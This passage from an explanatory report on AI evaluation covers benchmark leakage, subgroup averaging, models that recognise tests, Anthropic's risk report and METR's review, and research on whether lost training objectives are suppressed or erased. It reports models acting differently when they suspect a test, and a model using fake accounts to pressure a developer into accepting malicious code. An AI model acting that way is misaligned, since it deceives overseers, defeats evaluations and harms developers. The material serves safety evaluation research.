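The company can reduce the problem by keeping three separate sets of questions: one for the reward, one for choosing checkpoints, and a sealed one that it uses only on the version it intends to release. It must also keep replacing the sealed questions, which lose their value once they leak into training data or become too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban report an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were so saturated that they no longer separated the leading models well.

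Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard for outsiders to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Developers could help by stating which tests, or close variants of them, they used in any way for training or selection.

### Averages over different groups

A rising average can hide a collapse in one group of users. Suppose 5% of the honesty questions are in Turkish, and honesty falls from 80% to 40% on those but rises from 80% to 83% on the rest. The overall score still rises from 80% to about 81%.

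The Turkish group has 80 of the test's 1,600 questions, which is enough to detect a fall that large. A group that makes up 1% of the test would have only 16, and the company could easily miss a loss of 20 points. It should decide in advance which groups matter and write extra questions for the small ones. It can then weight the results to match real use when it calculates the average, and apply the tolerated loss to each group separately.

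Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behaviour under attack and the company's disclosures as separate kinds of evidence instead of merging them into one safety score.

### Models that notice the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Current models often recognise tests, and some change their behaviour as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

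Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, recognises a share s of the tests, and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. It then misbehaves in 2%/(1 − s) of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises 43% of tests, that rate is 3.5%, which is not very different from 2%. If it recognises 90%, the rate is 20%. The 43% in Anthropic's audits can't be put straight into this formula, because awareness may have made some choices worse and others better. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

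Models' awareness of being tested also makes improvements hard to interpret. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's developer. Newer Claude models did this less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

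To get some evidence of whether newer models behave better only because they recognise tests, developers can compare just the runs in which the models show no sign of suspicion. If the newer models still behave better, awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a model may suspect a test without writing that it does, and the scenarios that arouse no suspicion may differ in other ways. A stronger check would be to change the model's belief that it is being tested, by making the same scenario more or less realistic or by altering the internal activity associated with tests, and then measure how much its behaviour changes.

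### How far the evidence reaches

In August 2026 Anthropic used evidence of this kind to argue that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Only the last depends directly on how the current models behaved when tested. The report's stated limitations include that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

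Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

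A test is weak evidence if it would probably give the same result whether or not the model is faulty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that a sound model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a faulty model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If a faulty model passes 80% of the time, because it recognises the tests or because they don't cover the fault, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.6%. The developer sees the same result in both cases. To know how strong that evidence is, they have to plant faults in test models and count how many the tests catch.

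Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Their judgement will also go out of date. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as the models become more capable, even if every alignment score stays the same.

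## Finding out whether a lost objective is suppressed or erased, and restoring it

Suppose the appliance assistant used to admit ignorance on 80% of the questions it had no basis for answering, and now does so on only 40%. A new instruction or a few dozen examples may bring the habit back if training has only suppressed it, but if training has erased it, the company may need as much data as it took to teach the habit the first time.

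The difference also matters for abilities that developers wanted to remove, because a suppressed ability can return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that facts researchers had removed from a model's output reappeared after fine-tuning on harmless text, especially text with a similar sentence structure.

### Prompts and examples

The easiest test is to change the prompt. The company can tell the assistant to say when it lacks information, or ask it how sure it is. If the assistant then answers honestly again, the ability is still in the model, since a prompt changes no parameters. If it doesn't, the company has learned little, because some other prompt might have worked.

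The company can then put a few honest answers in the prompt as examples. This may reveal abilities that a plain instruction misses, but language models can also pick up a new pattern from examples. It should therefore give the same examples to a similar model that never had honesty training. If that model becomes just as honest, the examples may have taught the behaviour to both.

### Prediction error on old data

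A developer can also measure how well the model predicts text that shows the old ability, such as the honest answers from its earlier training. A low error is good evidence that the ability survives, but a high error is ambiguous, because any training that makes honest answers less likely will raise the error whether or not the ability remains.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* avoids this problem by changing where the old material appears. The researchers trained a small network on English and French passages, then on English alone. Its error on French text rose quickly, but its error on English text that followed a French passage stayed low for longer. So the network stopped writing French well before step 100 but could still use French text to predict what came next. Its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100.

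### Speed of relearning

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Researchers can look for the same effect in a model by comparing it with one that never had the ability:

savings = (steps the other model needs − steps this model needs) / steps the other model needs

Here is an invented example. Three versions of the appliance assistant all admit ignorance on 40% of the relevant questions. The company trains each on the same honest answers until it reaches 75%, and repeats the process three times:

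| Earlier training | Steps needed in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, then short answers | 45, 50, 55 | 50 |
| Politeness, then short answers | 150, 160, 170 | 160 |
| Short answers only | 190, 200, 210 | 200 |

Compared with the version trained only on short answers, the savings are (200 − 50)/200, or 75%. The politeness version shows that 40 of the 150 steps saved could come from any earlier training of this kind. The other 110 steps are evidence that something specific to honesty has survived.

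Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, made this comparison with speech-recognition models to study children who lose their first language after adoption abroad. They trained models on German and then on French, until accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as on mismatched audio. When retrained on German, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. The reduction was still 12.8% compared with models that had learned English before French, so most of it depended on having learned German specifically. However, the reduction was small enough to put this case much closer to erasure than the invented one.

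Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure. In another experiment, *Two Timescales of Forgetting* trained a network on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half the rules. Soon after the network stopped using the other half, it could relearn the missing rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network could learn them. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. After very long fine-tuning, only the top-level rules were still faster to relearn than to learn from scratch. The relearning test used a single network, so the exact speeds are uncertain.

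A relearning test also brings back the ability being tested, so it suits only harmless abilities that the developer would be content for the model to regain.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. If a probe can detect that a customer is asking about a feature the oven doesn't have, that information is still present in the assistant's activations.

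The main objection is that a probe can find information the model no longer uses. The assistant's activations might distinguish real features from imaginary ones even though its answers describe both with equal confidence. A probe is also trained on labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training.

The speech experiment shows how to deal with both problems. Probes for German speech sounds worked best in the middle layers, even in models never trained on German. Plantinga and colleagues therefore compared probe results between models with and without early German training, and found the largest difference in the first four layers. To test whether relearning relied on those layers, they swapped groups of layers between the two kinds of model. Swapping the first four reduced the advantage of early German training most. Changing part of a network and measuring the effect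 gives much better evidence of what the network uses than a probe's accuracy does.

### Toxic components that training bypassed

In an early study of this kind, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and used it to find components of a GPT-2 model that made toxic words more likely. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless text, with the harmless text marked as preferred. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

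The toxic components had barely changed. Small changes throughout the network had shifted its activations so that they triggered these components less often. The researchers could reactivate the components and make the model toxic again, so training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a habit such as honesty may be harder to trace to particular components than the use of offensive words.

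### Forgetting that a little training reverses

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) devised a retraining test that cannot teach the model the answers. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

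To find out what the model still knew, they retrained copies of it on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so correct answers had to come from knowledge the model already had. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy saved at step 150, and to 96% for the copy saved at the end of the training on new people.

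They also restored refusals in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on ten examples designed to make the model completely obedient had reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals raised it to about 99%. This repair needs very little data, but it is weaker evidence of suppression, because a model without any safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples. The score covered only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have done equally well.

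*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that such repairs take little effort because the training that causes the loss mainly disrupts the first few words of an answer.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. In one experiment, they saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The difference was sometimes substantial (0.159 against 0.202) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against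 0.1721).

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews changed fastest and ended up less positive than the others. The change then slowed, which they interpret as the models settling near their pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

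Their explanation depends on the amount of data. If a model has seen 1,000 times as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, their theorem implies that a little new data worsens its fit to the fine-tuning text roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. But the theorem describes a model fitted to all the data together, so it ignores the order of training. The film-review experiment may also have a simpler explanation, since negative reviews teach negativity directly and any score falls more slowly as it nears its minimum.

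These studies don't show that post-training is always superficial. Ulurmak and Kurban accept that, in the models researchers have examined, post-training may change refusals more easily than knowledge or reasoning, but they warn against concluding that it affects only style.

### How new facts hide old ones

Newer work explains how a model can fail on a fact it still stores. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris a score of 5, Rome 3 and a company called Acme 2 (the numbers are invented). The developers then fine-tune it on thousands of questions whose answers are company names, which adds 4 to every company's score whatever the question. Acme now has the highest score, 6, so the model gives the wrong answer. Paris still scores higher than Rome, so the fact has survived, and subtracting the 4 points from every company's score would bring back the right answer.

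Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found such a shared shift in small networks and showed that subtracting it removed the sudden loss of old facts. They then tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using facts it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. When they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered without further training on them, and later declined slowly. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered.

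Most of the loss in the second case was suppression, although it looked like erasure. The researchers took the total change to each of the model's weight matrices and removed the single direction in which it was largest. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts somewhat. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

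### When suppression becomes erasure

Suppressed abilities eventually disappear if training continues. In the grammar experiments of *Two Timescales of Forgetting*, the network quickly stopped using the missing rules because every batch pushed it to do so. Its internal representation of those rules decayed much later, as random differences between batches accumulated.

The number of steps before suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number before erasure was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to erasure. A strong enough penalty pulling the parameters back towards their starting values kept the representations intact for the whole run but did not prevent suppression. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero,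 made erasure happen sooner.

These networks had only 12.6 million parameters. A similar delay appeared in only some cases in code-writing models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, so nobody can yet use these formulas to calculate how long a lost objective will stay recoverable in a large model.

### Removing the training material

To keep an ability out of a model, developers can remove the relevant material from its training data. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with cyberattack material before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

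| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because finding and exploiting flaws relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. For a similar reason, Avida's digital organisms kept unrewarded functions that shared code with a rewarded one.

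The scores also don't measure how easily the released model could regain the missing 9.5 points. It may never have learned the techniques involved, or it may have learned some of them in K3's original training and stopped using them. This matters more for an open model than for one a company runs on its own servers, because Moonshot can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

### Restoring a lost objective

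Putting a lost objective back into the reward restores the behaviour only if the model still shows it sometimes. If the assistant admits ignorance in only one answer in 1,000, 1.6% of groups of 16 answers would contain an honest answer to reinforce. If developers first raised the rate to 20% with a short round of training on examples, 97% of groups would contain one.

Replaying old data is more direct, but it restores only what the data covers. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a three-billion-parameter model to be more helpful and harmless, which made it worse at translation and reading comprehension. They replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as new data, but this worked less well than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect this was because the replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Replay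 should work better for a narrow objective such as the assistant's honesty, where the company can reuse all of the original examples.

Averaging combines the weights of the model before and after the training that caused the loss:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_before + α·θ_after

The arithmetic is the same as in rewarded soups, but this method needs only two copies from the same training history. It can work even if training has erased the ability, because the earlier copy still has it.

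Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, several penalties for changing the model, and other methods. Averaging gave better trade-offs between the new reward and the old abilities than nearly all of them, though it still gave up some of the reward. Averaging only the lowest layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, so they developed a version of averaging that chooses a different α for each part of the network.

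Later results are less favourable to averaging. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the alignment tax but lost much of the gain in safety, and gradient projection did better on both. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) uses averaging to restore calibration, which Lin and colleagues had not measured. Rescaling a model's confidence can also correct its calibration, but it cannot make the model's answers more accurate.

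For the appliance assistant, the company could try α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, discard any version below its honesty floor, and keep the most accurate of the rest. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a repair method with a similar check. The method restores safety in small steps and reverses some of them if performance on the new task falls by more than 5%.
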